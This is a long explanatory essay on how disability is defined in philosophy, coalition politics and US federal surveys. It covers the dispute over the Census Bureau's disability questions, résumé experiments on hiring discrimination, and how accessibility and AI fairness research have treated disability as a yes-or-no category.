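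Barnes answered that for many people disability is more about the bodily difference itself than about how others treat them; someone with chronic pain, for example, may think first of the pain. She also doubted that people could take pride in a trait defined by the exclusion it provokes. The encyclopedia entry replies that people do take pride in racialised features that others despise, either in the feature itself or in how they have responded to oppression. This seems right, so the objection about pride looks weaker than the one about pain.

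### Marginalised functioning

Jenkins and Webster look for something that depends on both the body and society. Builders and organisers rely on assumptions about what people can typically do, such as climb stairs. These assumptions are default norms even where a building has a ramp, because its designers had to remember to add the ramp as a special provision. A person has *marginalised functioning* in a context if at least one of the default norms used there to build shared spaces and structure ordinary interactions is one they physically cannot satisfy.

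Most people can swim, but being unable to swim is not marginalised functioning, because towns have footpaths rather than canals. Michael Phelps has unusually long arms but can do everything his surroundings require, since door handles and light switches need only a minimum reach. A Deaf woman has marginalised functioning in the wider United Kingdom but not in a Deaf community space, which may be why people disagree about whether deafness is a disability. Black Americans under segregation were physically able to use the water fountains they were legally barred from, so racial exclusion does not count as marginalised functioning.

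Jenkins and Webster's examples of defaults include the assumption that strangers can easily understand a person's speech. The interview software described earlier depends on this assumption, and the applicant who stutters may not meet it. The man with diabetes does, but he may not meet the timed test's default that people can work through it without stopping to eat.

Jenkins and Webster offer three ways to define disability in terms of marginalised functioning. The simplest equates the two, so a climber who breaks a leg and uses a wheelchair for a month is briefly disabled, which some people will find hard to accept. The second also requires oppression, which excludes the climber but makes disability bad by definition. The third requires the marginalised functioning to last. Jenkins and Webster defend this requirement by comparing the climber with a permanent wheelchair user. If a museum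 has no ramp, the climber misses one exhibition and the permanent user misses all of them, so the permanent user has a much stronger reason to join a movement for ramps.

The concept of marginalised functioning still does not fit some cases. People may refuse to shake hands with someone whose hand has a skin disfigurement, but the person can physically shake hands, so they do not have marginalised functioning in that respect. British discrimination law, however, counts facial disfigurement as a disability. The concept would also exclude people whom others wrongly regard as impaired, but the Americans with Disabilities Act covers them.

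The concept also covers only physical functioning. Jenkins and Webster show why it is hard to extend by comparing two people in Italy who cannot speak Italian. One is an English speaker who has just arrived, and the other has lived there all her life and cannot use any language because of a cognitive disability. Neither meets the local default of speaking Italian, so a definition would have to consider who could learn it to tell them apart.

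### Inability and entitlement

Other philosophers start from the ordinary idea that a disabled person is unable to do something. On Alex Gregory's definition (2020), a disabled person has less ability than most people to do some particular thing, partly because of unusual features of their body and not because of anyone's attitudes to those features. The clause about attitudes is meant to exclude inabilities caused by racism or homophobia. Gregory accepts that being unable to roll your tongue is a disability, though one rarely worth mentioning.

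*Disability* lists two awkward results of Gregory's definition. A person with light skin cannot work all day in moderate sun without burning, which is a significant inability with a bodily cause, but nobody considers it a disability. If teachers wrongly believe that a child with Down syndrome cannot learn, the child may never acquire skills that were within reach, and the definition excludes this inability because attitudes partly explain it.

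Jessica Begon (2021) adds justice to the definition. Begon defines a disability as a restriction in the ability to do things that people are *entitled* to be able to do, resulting from the interaction of atypical functioning with a person's circumstances and resources. Nobody is entitled to be able to roll their tongue or sit unprotected in the sun all day, so being unable to do so is not a disability. The definition therefore depends on a theory of entitlements. If the theory takes costs into account, a person might stop being disabled because helping them became too expensive. If it ignores costs, a short person might be entitled to be able to dunk a basketball.

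### Why should theorists follow activists?

In *Disability as solidarity*, Dougherty (2020) asks why theorists should adopt a category just because activists find it useful. We might need the concept of an "Aryan race" to explain what white supremacists do, but we should still regard that race as a myth.

Dougherty considers two answers. The first is that theorists and activists both want to explain injustice, and the category helps them describe what people with deafness, achondroplasia (a common cause of short stature) and multiple sclerosis share, such as stigma and a lack of accommodation. The second is that theorists should help replace an ideology that demeans disabled people with a better one, and should adopt whichever category helps most. That could mean defining disability as whatever the disability pride movement celebrates.

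Barnes (2020), in *Replies to Commentaries*, sides with explanation. She thinks philosophers should believe things because they are true, even though false beliefs can sometimes be very effective politically. Disabled people might well be better off, for example, if everyone believed that disability makes people especially wise or kind. The social model has been enormously effective, and Barnes is grateful for its influence although she thinks it is false. She hopes that understanding promotes justice, but admits that she has limited evidence for this. She takes the disability movement's success at organising people as evidence that something real unites them, though this evidence could be overturned.

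This seems the better answer where a tester uses the category to measure something, because the resulting figure is meant to be accurate.

Barnes is less sure that physical, psychological and cognitive disabilities belong together. They share a stigma, but gay people have also been stigmatised as supposedly defective. The three kinds also differ from one another. Whether constant fear is an anxiety disorder depends on what the person is responding to, since it would be a normal reaction in a war zone. Whether someone has multiple sclerosis doesn't depend on what they are responding to. Depression can distort a person's report of how their life is going, whereas a spinal injury cannot. The movement asks for accommodation, but nobody asks employers to accommodate pyromania. Some people with cognitive disabilities cannot organise for themselves, so others have to advocate for them.

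Shelley Tremain, drawing on Michel Foucault, doubts the search for a shared trait. She describes disability as an apparatus of laws, norms and habits through which people who see themselves as normal manage those they consider deviant. Jonas-Sébastien Beaudry (2020) thinks that philosophers often disagree because they are discussing different things, such as impairment, oppression or legal duties. He sees only a family resemblance among these uses and no reason to seek a single definition. A fixed definition might also keep us from noticing people with similar needs who fall outside it. Defenders of a single definition reply in *Disability* that a broad, shared one helps build a larger and stronger coalition. Both can be right, because a definition that suits a movement may not suit a statistical test.

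### What a label would have to record

The definitions would require a tester to record very different things.

| Definition | What the record would have to contain |
|---|---|
| Elizabeth Barnes | The person's bodily condition, and whether the movement's rules cover it in that context |
| Lim | The condition, the interests it constrains, its standing in medicine, and whether the movement's rules cover it |
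| Howard and Aas | What other people assume about the person's body or mind, and the exclusion that results |
| Jenkins and Webster | Which defaults of a particular setting the person cannot meet, and perhaps for how long |
| Gregory | What the person is less able to do than most people, and why |
| Begon | Which abilities the person lacks despite being entitled to them |

Ticking a box does not make someone disabled under any of these definitions. A disabled person who leaves the box blank because they dislike the word is still disabled, but the data does not record it. A tick also leaves out most of what the table lists. Barnes's definition comes closest to a yes or no, but the answer depends on a condition that the form may not have asked about.

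Jenkins and Webster's concept is probably the most useful one for the employer with the interview software. A form could ask applicants which parts of the process they could not do as designed. The deaf applicant would mention the spoken questions, the woman who stutters the spoken answers, and the man with diabetes the lack of breaks. These answers would show the employer what to change. The form would not reveal a recruiter who rejects everyone who discloses epilepsy, since those applicants may be able to do every part of the process. To find that recruiter, a tester would need a record of what the recruiter knew or assumed, which is central to Howard and Aas's account. Beaudry's advice to choose a definition that fits the purpose therefore suits a tester well, although tests based on different definitions would not be comparable.

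### Other coalitions

Other groups have drawn and redrawn their boundaries for similar reasons, with governments often involved.

Student activists in California popularised the name "Asian American" in 1968. Chinese, Japanese and Filipino students had different languages and religions, and some of their families came from countries that had recently been at war with each other. They shared a history of being excluded by American immigration law and treated as foreigners. They also had a reason to unite because outsiders failed to tell them apart. In 1982, at a time of anger over Japanese car imports, two white autoworkers near Detroit beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American, to death, and people of many Asian backgrounds organised in protest.

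Federal statisticians adopted a wider category, "Asian or Pacific Islander", in 1977. Native Hawaiians later asked to leave it. They made up about 3% of the group, so its combined figures mostly described Asian Americans and hid Native Hawaiians' lower incomes. They wanted to join the category for American Indians, but tribal governments objected, and in 1997 the government gave Pacific Islanders their own category. Some Southeast Asian groups have since campaigned for separate figures within "Asian". Some Chinese American organisations have opposed such splits, fearing that officials would use the data against them.

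The category "Hispanic" owes much to Congress and federal officials. Mexican Americans in the Southwest, Puerto Ricans in New York and Cubans in Florida differed in citizenship, politics and race. Most had a Spanish-speaking background, and many faced discrimination in schools and jobs. Activists wanted national statistics to support claims for funds and civil rights enforcement, and in 1976 Congress required agencies to collect data on Americans of Spanish origin. "Latino", which became part of the official name in 1997, refers to Latin America, so unlike "Hispanic" it usually includes Brazilians and excludes Spaniards. Many people in the category prefer to identify by their family's country of origin.

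In "LGBTQ", lesbian, gay and bisexual describe whom a person is attracted to, while transgender describes a person's gender. Police harassed people in all these groups, employers fired them and doctors classified them as ill. Many lesbians organised separately in the 1970s because of sexism among gay men, and the AIDS crisis brought lesbians and gay men closer together. Bisexual and transgender activists then pressed for inclusion, especially in the 1990s. In 2007 Democrats in the US House dropped gender identity from a bill against job discrimination to help it pass, and most of the movement's organisations opposed the shortened bill. Some groups have asked for a split, including the LGB Alliance, founded in Britain in 2019. Carastathis cites the organiser Carmen Vázquez, who argued that the American movement's focus on sexual orientation weakened its alliances, because the movement had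 no agenda on racism, sexism or economic injustice.

"Women of colour" became a political name around the 1977 National Women's Conference in Houston, where Black women brought their own agenda and women from other minority groups asked to join it. These women shared a position between two movements, one led mostly by white women and the other mostly by men. Their needs could differ sharply, for instance on immigration law or the rights of Native American tribes. Some Black women object to the term when it hides problems specific to them.

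Carastathis describes Somos Hermanas ("We Are Sisters"), an organisation that tried to work across such differences. It began in 1984 with a trip to Nicaragua by lesbian and straight women of several races, and later opened chapters in several American cities. Carastathis uses it to answer critics who fear that attention to internal differences will split movements into tiny groups. The example only partly answers them, because the organisation dissolved in 1990 after its members struggled to divide their energy among several movements.

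Unlike the other names, "women of colour" has no box on federal forms. A tester creates the group by combining race and sex, which includes every woman not recorded as white, whether or not she has anything to do with the coalition.

### The federal race and ethnicity standards

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, sets the categories that federal agencies use when they ask about race and ethnicity. Its 1977 standards had four races and treated Hispanic origin as a separate question. The 1997 revision put Asians and Pacific Islanders in separate categories and let people choose more than one race.

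In March 2024 OMB revised the standards again. It merged race and Hispanic origin into one question, partly because many Hispanic people had found that none of the listed races fitted them. Some Afro-Latino scholars feared that the merged question would make Black Latinos harder to count. OMB also added a category for people of Middle Eastern or North African origin, which Arab American organisations had sought for decades because the standards classified them as white. The two changes brought the minimum number of categories to seven. Agencies had to collect data on more detailed groups by default, such as Chinese, Filipino or Vietnamese within "Asian", and had five years to comply.

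The debate in 2026 is about whether the US government should ask about race at all. In September, Hansi Lo Wang (2026) of NPR reported in *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* that the Trump administration had proposed to stop asking about race in the census. A Commerce Department official encouraged the public to comment on the proposal (Robles, 2026, *Inside Commerce efforts to break data siloes and improve integrity*). It was still a proposal in November, when Grossi (2026), in *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap*, summarised a warning by Paul Starr, co-editor of *The American Prospect*. Starr was also concerned about a plan to end employers' reports on the race and sex of their staff, which cover roughly 50 million workers.

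Census figures also provide the denominators for birth, death and disease rates, and many surveys use them to check that their samples are representative. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) warns that dropping the race and ethnicity questions could speed up wider cuts to demographic data. Without a question on race, the census could not provide data on the detailed groups that the 2024 standards require, or the separate figures that Native Hawaiians won in 1997.

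## How much do the people counted as disabled differ from one another?

Since 2024, federal standards have split "Asian" and "Hispanic" into more detailed groups, but disability has no comparable list. Most federal surveys identify disabled people with six yes-or-no questions (the ACS-6), which the Census Bureau has used in its American Community Survey since 2008. Researchers use the answers to estimate how many disabled people have jobs or live in poverty. People the questions miss are counted as non-disabled, so the differences researchers find between disabled and non-disabled people depend partly on how the questions are worded.

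### Who counts as disabled in a survey

Respondents to the ACS-6 count as disabled if they answer yes to any of its six questions. The questions cover deafness or serious difficulty hearing; blindness or serious difficulty seeing even with glasses; serious difficulty concentrating, remembering or making decisions; serious difficulty walking or climbing stairs; difficulty bathing or dressing; and difficulty doing errands alone.

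Many other countries use the Washington Group Short Set. According to *Harmonizing Disability Data To Improve Disability Research And Policy*, the UN Statistical Commission created the group in 2001 to produce internationally comparable figures. *Measuring disability and monitoring the UN Convention* (Madans, Loeb and Altman, 2011) lists the set's six questions, which ask about difficulty communicating instead of errands. Respondents choose between no difficulty, some difficulty, a lot of difficulty and "cannot do it at all". Only the last two answers count as a disability.

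A survey can also ask people directly whether they are disabled. In September 2025, 20.9% of 1,000 American adults identified as having a disability, according to Verasight's *Few Americans identify as disabled*.

The three job applicants described earlier show how much the choice matters. The deaf applicant counts under the ACS-6. The woman who stutters probably doesn't, because none of its questions concerns speech. The Washington Group set includes a question about being understood, but she would count only if she reported a lot of difficulty. The man with diabetes could truthfully answer no to every question in both sets.

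Hall, Kurth and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Measures Of Functional Difficulty With Self-Identified Disability*, gave the ACS-6 and the Washington Group questions to the same 2,164 adults aged 18 to 64, recruited through disability organisations and an online marketplace for survey takers. All of them had already said that a condition affected their daily activities or required special equipment. On the ACS-6, 19.5% answered no to every question and so would not have counted as disabled. The Washington Group's official cut-off would have excluded 43.1%, but counting everyone who reported at least "some difficulty" would have excluded only 4.4%.

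People with some kinds of disability were much more likely to go uncounted. Among people whose main disability was a chronic illness, 32% answered no to all six ACS questions, compared with 23% of those with a mental illness and 3% of those with a sensory disability. The uncounted included people with schizophrenia, multiple sclerosis and congestive heart failure. Hall and colleagues suspect that the word "difficulty" is part of the problem. The questions may miss someone who has no difficulty dressing because they have a good carer, or someone who avoids stairs and so does not think of climbing them as difficult.

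Some people are also counted as disabled for a reason unrelated to their main disability. Of those who described their main disability as physical, 78% reported difficulty walking and 12% answered no to every question. The remaining 10% were counted only because of another difficulty, such as concentrating, so a researcher looking for people with mobility impairments would miss them.

Because these respondents were volunteers, it helps to compare them with a national sample. In *Comparative performance of disability measures*, Landes, Hall and colleagues (2025) used 2010 to 2018 data from the National Health Interview Survey (NHIS), a large federal survey. They selected adults who said that one of eight conditions limited their activities, then checked how many of them each set of questions counted as disabled.

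| Condition limiting the person's activities | Counted by the ACS-6 | Counted by the Washington Group set |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing disability | 94% | 68% |
| Vision disability | 91% | 66% |
| Intellectual disability | 89% | 51% |
| Other developmental disability | 83% | 52% |
| Birth defect | 83% | 51% |
| Diabetes | 81% | 46% |
| Depression, anxiety or emotional problem | 80% | 46% |
| Cancer | 74% | 47% |

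Both question sets work best for hearing and vision, which they mention by name. But the gap between the two sets is larger than the gap between conditions, and the ACS-6 identifies most people in every row.

That result depends on starting with people whose condition already limits them. *Federal Surveys Undercount People with Disabilities* (2026), by an economist at the Social Security Administration, instead starts with anyone aged 18 to 64 who has ever had one of four conditions. Only 34% of those who had ever had cancer, diabetes or epilepsy counted as disabled under the ACS-6, as did 38% of those who had ever had a major depressive episode.

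This wider group is based on the legal definition of disability. Since Congress amended the Americans with Disabilities Act in 2008, the definition has included conditions that substantially limit a bodily function, such as endocrine function, even if the person can do everything the survey questions cover. It also includes people with a record of such a condition. Counting all four conditions would raise the disability rate among working-age adults from 11% to about 27%, or 33 million more people. Because of the word "ever," that total includes people who had one depressive episode decades ago, many of whom would not expect to be counted as disabled. But even among people who currently had one of the conditions, fewer than half counted as disabled under the survey questions.

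The economist also found that the same six questions gave disability rates ranging across federal surveys from 11.1% of working-age adults in the American Community Survey to 16.2% in a survey on drug use and health. The surveys' different contexts may explain some of this.

Asking people directly whether they have a disability identifies a group that only partly overlaps with the one the ACS-6 identifies. In *Impairment and Disability Identity and Perceptions of Trust, Respect, and Fairness*, Salinger, Feltz and colleagues (2023) asked 1,854 adults the ACS-6 questions and also "Do you have a disability?" Hall, Goddard and colleagues (2024) report in *Counting everyone* that the ACS-6 missed about 40% of those who said they had one.

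Hall and colleagues (2024) asked 1,916 adults a broader question than the six American Community Survey questions (ACS-6), namely whether they had any health condition, mental health condition or disability lasting six months or more. Of these adults, 97.4% said yes, while 88.8% said yes to at least one ACS-6 question. The broad question missed only 1.7% of people with a mental illness, compared with 17.8% for the ACS-6. But the researchers recruited through disability, chronic illness and mental health organisations, so their results can show whom a question misses but not whom it wrongly includes. For example, someone with mild, well-controlled high blood pressure could say yes to the broad question.

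Landes, Swenor and colleagues (2025), in *The Disability Mismatch*, give some further support to using a single question. In a nationally representative survey of 2,169 adults, they found that such a question identified disabled people both with and without the difficulties that the ACS-6 covers.

### The dispute over the Census Bureau's questions

In October 2023 the Census Bureau proposed replacing the ACS-6 with questions based on the Washington Group set. The Census Bureau (2024) said the new questions would reflect international standards and advances in measuring disability. Supporters also wanted the detail that graded answers provide. Julie Weeks of the National Center for Health Statistics, which runs the NHIS, argued that forcing people to answer yes or no "masks a great deal of nuance", as quoted in WPR's *A controversial Census Bureau proposal could shrink the U.S. disability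 rate*.

The Census Bureau had already tested the new questions, and Newser's *After Backlash, Census Bureau Halts Disability Changes* gives the results. The share of respondents counted as disabled was 13.9% with the existing questions and 8.1% with the proposed ones, or 31.7% if "some difficulty" also counted.

The argument was largely about where to set the cut-off for counting someone as disabled. Nearly three times as many people reported only some difficulty as reported a lot or more, and the official cut-off grouped everyone with only some difficulty with people who had none. A lower cut-off would have missed far fewer disabled people, but it would have included many whose difficulties were slight. The bureau could have published the full range of answers, as Weeks's argument implies, but agencies that use one disability rate would still have needed a cut-off.

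Disability groups feared that a lower rate would lead to less money for services, and they objected that the bureau had not consulted them. The National Council on Disability (2023), a federal advisory body, formally recommended against the change. The bureau received more than 12,000 comments on its survey plans, most of them raising concerns about the disability questions, according to Michigan Public's *The Census Bureau is dropping a controversial proposal to change disability statistics* (2024). The bureau dropped the proposal in February 2024.

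Federal agencies and disability organisations met that September to discuss what data they needed. Disability Scoop's *Census Hits Pause On Revising Disability Questions* (2024) reported that the bureau's director then promised to keep the questions unchanged in 2025 and 2026, and to change nothing later without input from disabled people. The yes-or-no questions were still in use in July 2026, when National Disability Rights Network's *Make It Count* (2026) set out advocates' requests for better questions, accessible forms and more local data before the 2030 census. Advocates also reported that many disabled people don't take part because they fear how the government might use their answers.

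The dispute has since moved to the NHIS, which already used the Washington Group questions. Its managers plan to cut the adult questionnaire from 490 health questions to between 200 and 225 in 2028, because costs are rising and fewer people respond. ABC News' *Americans with disabilities worry about proposed changes to major national health survey* (2026) reports that some advocates and researchers warn the shorter survey could misclassify up to a quarter of wheelchair users, and more than a third of blind or deaf people, as not disabled. Officials expect the final cuts to be milder than earlier proposals suggested.

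The National Center for Health Statistics' *Redesigned National Health Interview Survey (NHIS) 2028 Adult Questionnaire Draft* (August 2026) keeps the six Washington Group topics and adds graded questions about errands and social activities. Public comments closed on 20 October, according to the center's *2028 NHIS Questionnaire Redesign*.

A strict cut-off for disability can make disabled people look both less numerous and worse off, because it leaves out those with milder or single impairments. Landes, Swenor and Vaitsiakhovich (2023), in *Counting disability in the National Health Interview Survey and its consequence*, linked survey answers from 2011 and 2012 to deaths up to 2019. The Washington Group set counted fewer than half of the people whom the ACS questions counted, and most of those it did count had several disabilities. It therefore overstated disabled people's risk of dying.

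### Work and income by type of disability

Employment rates differ almost as much between types of disability as between disabled and non-disabled people. Cornell University's *Disability Status Report* for 2018, which uses the American Community Survey, put the employment rate at about 38% for disabled adults aged 21 to 64 and 80% for non-disabled adults. Among disabled people, the rate was a little over half for those with a hearing difficulty and about one in six for those who had difficulty bathing or dressing. Employment among disabled Americans has risen since then, so these rates are out of date.

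These categories overlap because a person can report several difficulties. They also mix type with severity. Difficulty bathing or dressing usually indicates a serious impairment, whatever its cause, so the low employment rate among people who report it is weak evidence about any one condition.

Hall and colleagues' 2022 survey avoids the overlap because each person chose one main type. The figures below describe its volunteers, not the country.

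| Main disability | People | Has a job | Works full time | Low income | Has a college degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory | 93 | 75% | 43% | 29% | 59% |
| Mental illness | 572 | 66% | 35% | 41% | 44% |
| Chronic illness | 526 | 64% | 33% | 33% | 49% |
| Intellectual or cognitive | 63 | 60% | 25% | 45% | 21% |
| Physical or mobility | 589 | 60% | 33% | 36% | 50% |
| Developmental | 86 | 58% | 17% | 50% | 52% |
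| Neurological | 235 | 51% | 29% | 38% | 51% |
| Everyone in the sample | 2,164 | 62% | 33% | 37% | 48% |

"Low income" means below 138% of the federal poverty level. The sample included no non-disabled people for comparison. Its members were unusually well educated, which probably helps explain why so many had jobs. The sample also probably left out many people with severe intellectual disabilities and people without regular internet access.

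Still, the groups rank differently depending on the outcome measured. People with neurological conditions were the least likely to have a job, but people with developmental disabilities were the poorest, even though their employment rate was higher and over half had degrees. Most of those with jobs worked part time. An analyst who looked only at whether people had jobs would miss this. The smaller groups have fewer than a hundred members, so a difference of a few points between them could easily be chance.

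### How employers respond to different conditions

Differences in employment don't measure how much employers discriminate, since some impairments make some jobs harder and people also differ in education and health. To isolate discrimination, researchers send employers fictional applications that are alike except for the disability.

For *The Disability Employment Puzzle* (2018), Ameri, Schur and colleagues responded to 6,016 advertisements for accounting jobs in the United States. A third of the cover letters disclosed a spinal cord injury, a third disclosed Asperger's syndrome, and the rest mentioned no disability. The researchers chose these conditions because neither should make someone worse at accounting. Employers showed interest in roughly 5% of the applications that disclosed a disability, a rate 26% lower than the 6% to 7% for the others. The two disabilities produced almost the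 same result, even though one is physical and the other affects how people communicate. The gap was concentrated among experienced applicants and among private companies too small for the Americans with Disabilities Act to cover.

Other experiments suggest that the condition can matter. Hipes, Lucas and colleagues (2016), in *The Stigma of Mental Illness in the Labor Market*, sent 635 applications that mentioned either a past mental illness or a past physical injury. Those that mentioned mental illness received significantly fewer replies. In Norway, Bjørnshagen and Ugreninov (2021), in *Disability Disadvantage*, sent about 1,200 applications for 600 jobs, and those from wheelchair users were 48% less likely to get a positive reply. The American accountants faced a much smaller penalty, but the countries, jobs and letters also differed, so this doesn't show that employers mind wheelchairs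 more than Asperger's syndrome. Ranking the conditions fairly would require one experiment that included them all.

Such an experiment would have to be very large. Ameri and colleagues sent about 2,000 applications for each disability and got around a hundred expressions of interest each time. Testing twenty conditions this way would take about 40,000 applications, and more if race or sex also varied. This is probably why most experiments test one or two conditions, often wheelchair use or mental illness, and why there is little evidence about conditions such as epilepsy or a stutter.

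All these applicants disclosed their disability, but a real applicant may be able to avoid doing so. Wheelchair users usually can't hide their impairment at an interview, but someone with depression often can. *To Reduce Disability Bias in Technology, Start With Disability Data* (Aboulafia, Bogen and Swenor, 2024) describes several reasons people don't disclose, including fear of discrimination on job applications, grief and denial after becoming disabled, and guilt about not being "disabled enough". The experiments give applicants good reason to fear discrimination. People with hidden conditions may therefore be underrepresented among those who disclose, and a tester who finds little discrimination against people who disclosed learns nothing about those who thought it unsafe.

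### Differences that a diagnosis doesn't show

People with the same diagnosis can differ greatly, for example in when they became disabled. In Hall and colleagues' 2022 sample, the average age at onset was about 6 for people with sensory disabilities and 22 for those with neurological conditions. Someone deaf from early childhood and someone who loses their hearing at 50 would both answer yes to the same question about disability, but the first may have grown up signing, while the second may know no sign language and depend on captions.

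Conditions also come and go. Hall and colleagues cite research by Bryce Ward and others, who followed people's answers in another Census Bureau survey and found that more than half of those who ever answered yes to one of the six questions did not do so consistently. Some had temporary injuries or illnesses, and changes in health accompanied changes in answers. Others may have had a lasting condition with good and bad periods. The Americans with Disabilities Act covers conditions that are episodic or in remission if they would substantially limit the person when active, but a survey that asks about current difficulty may miss these conditions when they are inactive.

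Many people have several impairments. Among people with neurological conditions in the 2022 sample, 57% had serious difficulty concentrating and 49% had serious difficulty walking. Since only 86% reported any of the six difficulties, at least a fifth must have had both. Help designed for one difficulty may be useless to people who also have the other. For example, a long written guide to step-free routes may not help someone who can neither climb stairs nor concentrate on the text.

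Disabled people's risk of arrest also differs by race. In a national survey that followed young people into adulthood, about 43% of disabled people had been arrested by age 28, compared with 30% of others (McCauley 2017, *The Cumulative Probability of Arrest by Age 28 Years in the United States*). Among disabled people, the share was 55% for Black people and about 40% for white people. The 43% figure is therefore too low for Black disabled people and too high for white disabled people, and the 15-point gap between them is larger than the 13-point gap between disabled and non-disabled people. Arrests depend on what police do as well as on what the arrested person did, so these figures can't show how much of the difference is due to discrimination.

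Race and type of disability are hard to study together because the groups quickly become tiny. Hall and colleagues' sample of 2,164 was large for a survey of disabled people, but under 5% of its members were Black. Its percentages imply that it included about six Black people with a sensory disability and none with an intellectual disability. Women made up 71% of those with a chronic illness and 49% of those with an intellectual disability, so comparing those two types partly means comparing women with men.

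### What a yes-or-no field leaves out

Many datasets used to build or test software have no disability field. Aboulafia and colleagues point out that these datasets usually include disabled people without labeling them as disabled, so an auditor cannot compare their results with other people's. Other datasets include too few disabled people, often because the collectors did not reach those living in institutions.

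When a dataset has a yes/no field for disability, an auditor can't tell from a "yes" whether the person is deaf or depressed, how severe the impairment is, when it began or whether it affects them now. A "no" is just as hard to interpret, because many people with impairments also answer "no".

Hall and colleagues recommend a broad opening question, then one about the main condition and one about when it began or how long it will last. These questions would work well in a health survey, but on a job application they would ask for details that some employers would use against applicants. A rare condition might also identify an applicant even without a name. Employers could reduce the risk by keeping the answers from recruiters, but applicants would have to trust them to do so.

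The field also doesn't record how the form worded the question, and wording alone can change a fairness result. The employer with the interview software invited 84 of 200 disabled applicants (42%) and 400 of 800 others (50%). Suppose the form had mentioned long-term health conditions, and 100 applicants who ticked "no" had ticked "yes" instead. If 50 of those 100 were among the applicants invited, the rate for disabled applicants would have been 134 of 300, or about 45%, and the rate for the others would still have been 50% (350 of 700). The gap would have narrowed from 8 points to about 5 without any change in whom the software invited.

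## How has computing research treated disability as a category?

Accessibility researchers study how disabled people use technology, and they usually design for a single impairment, such as blindness. Fairness researchers, when they include disability at all, usually rely on a yes-or-no field. Some of the earliest critics of this approach were accessibility researchers.

### One impairment at a time

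American law encouraged early accessibility research. A 1986 amendment to the Rehabilitation Act called for guidelines on accessible electronic equipment, and a specialist conference, ASSETS, began in 1994. Until 2003, the field's professional body was called the Special Interest Group on Computers and the Physically Handicapped, a name that, like that of UPIAS in the 1970s, mentioned only physical impairments.

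For *What Do We Mean by "Accessibility Research"?* (2021), Mack, McDonnell and colleagues collected 836 papers published from 1994 to 2019 at ASSETS and at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction. They read the 506 from the last ten years of that period and recorded which communities each one aimed to help. At CHI they searched for general words such as "disability" and "impairment". They left out words for particular conditions, such as "blind" and "deaf", because these would have favoured the conditions they already had in mind.

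| Community | Papers, 2010–2019 | Share of the 506 | Papers on this community alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind or low vision | 220 | 43.5% | 208 |
| Motor or physical impairment | 72 | 14.2% | 59 |
| Deaf or hard of hearing | 57 | 11.3% | 43 |
| Cognitive impairment | 46 | 9.1% | 29 |
| Disability in general | 46 | 9.1% | 31 |
| Older adults | 45 | 8.9% | 29 |
| Autism | 31 | 6.1% | 21 |
| Intellectual or developmental disability | 14 | 2.8% | 8 |
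| Other | 46 | 9.1% | 20 |

A paper could count towards several communities, but only 7.1% covered more than one, excluding "other". The list has no row for speech impairments or chronic illness, so a paper about people like the applicant who stutters, or the one with diabetes, would probably have been counted under "other". Of the 20 papers that fitted only "other", seven were about colour vision.

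Researchers' aims also differed between disability communities. Nearly two-thirds of the papers on deaf people dealt with communication, such as live captions. For blind people, the most common aim was access to digital technology. For autistic people, changing the user's behaviour was one of the two most common aims. One app coached autistic students with advice such as "don't stare". Researchers often tried to change the computer for blind people but the person for autistic people, which is close to the split between the social and medical models of disability.

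In a separate count, Colley, Kränzle and Rukzio (2022) found that 27.85% of accessibility-related publications in HCI were about vision (*Accessibility-Related Publication Distribution in HCI Based on a Meta-Analysis*). They argued that research could better reflect how common different disabilities are. By that standard, vision gets too much attention, since only 4% of the working-age volunteers in Hall and colleagues' 2022 survey named a sensory disability as their main one.

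But prevalence is a doubtful standard for deciding how much research each disability should receive. Computers present information mostly on screens, so a blind person may be unable to use a program at all, while many people with a chronic illness can use it with some discomfort. The small share of research on cognitive and intellectual disability is harder to defend, because using software also requires reading, memory and concentration.

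The pattern continues in research on generative AI. According to *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026), a systematic review, most studies concentrate on visual impairment and on screen readers, the programs that read a page aloud. Cognitive, learning and neurodiverse needs get much less attention, which the review links to an old habit of working on faults that people can see or machines can detect. Software can check whether an image has a description much more easily than whether a page is confusing. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026), a paper on disabled programmers who use the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, describes the same emphasis on vision. It adds that treating neurodivergent developers as alike may hide differences in how they think and work.

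A researcher who works only with blind people learns a lot about screen readers, but designing for one impairment at a time works less well for people with several. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) sorted 110 participants into seven surveys by disability, with 15 or 16 people in each. Of these participants, 73.6% identified with more than one disability, and 76 reported a mental health condition. They all had degrees and some training related to diversity or disability, so they don't represent disabled people generally, but Hall and colleagues' 2022 survey also found a good deal of overlap between disabilities.

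Race gets even less attention. In 2020, before teaching a seminar, Harrington, Desai and colleagues searched a major computing archive for papers containing words like "race", "disability" and "Black". *Working at the Intersection of Race, Disability, and Accessibility* (2023) reports that they found very little on race and disability together, and that the results included papers on security black lists and on "race conditions", a type of software fault. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, and they acknowledge that more work has appeared since.

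They also argue more broadly that accessibility research mostly describes disabled people who are white, or who are well off and had access to higher education, partly because getting diagnosed with some conditions takes money and connections. Papers that do mention race often report the percentage of participants in each group without discussing race further. This neglect affects what researchers build. For instance, Deaf people in multilingual families need captions that can follow relatives who switch rapidly between languages.

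### Trewin on balanced data

Fairness researchers took up disability late. Trewin (2018), in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, wrote that researchers had found gender, race and age discrimination in machine-learning models but had not yet explored discrimination against disabled people. Trewin worked on accessibility at IBM, which had just balanced the training data for its own face-analysis system after researchers showed that such systems made far more errors on Black women than on white men. The change cut the gap roughly tenfold.

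Trewin argued that balancing a dataset would be much harder for disability. Impairments differ in kind and severity, many change over time, and one person can have several. A developer can balance a set of faces by collecting similar numbers of men and women with lighter and darker skin, but disability has too many forms and degrees for anyone to easily fill every combination.

Machine learning models find patterns that many examples share, so they learn little about an impairment that only one or two people in the data have. Developers often discard such records as noise. If they keep them, the model has to become more complicated to fit them, and it may overfit, learning the quirks of particular records instead of general patterns. Developers prefer simpler models, which may predict badly for people with rare impairments.

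Trewin's main example is a job with 1,000 applicants, 50 of them disabled. An AI system uses an online test, résumés and application letters to choose 20 people for interview. Suppose five applicants answer slowly because the test doesn't work well with their screen readers or magnifiers. The system may reject all five because of their response times. Removing disability from the data wouldn't help, because the system can reject them without that information.

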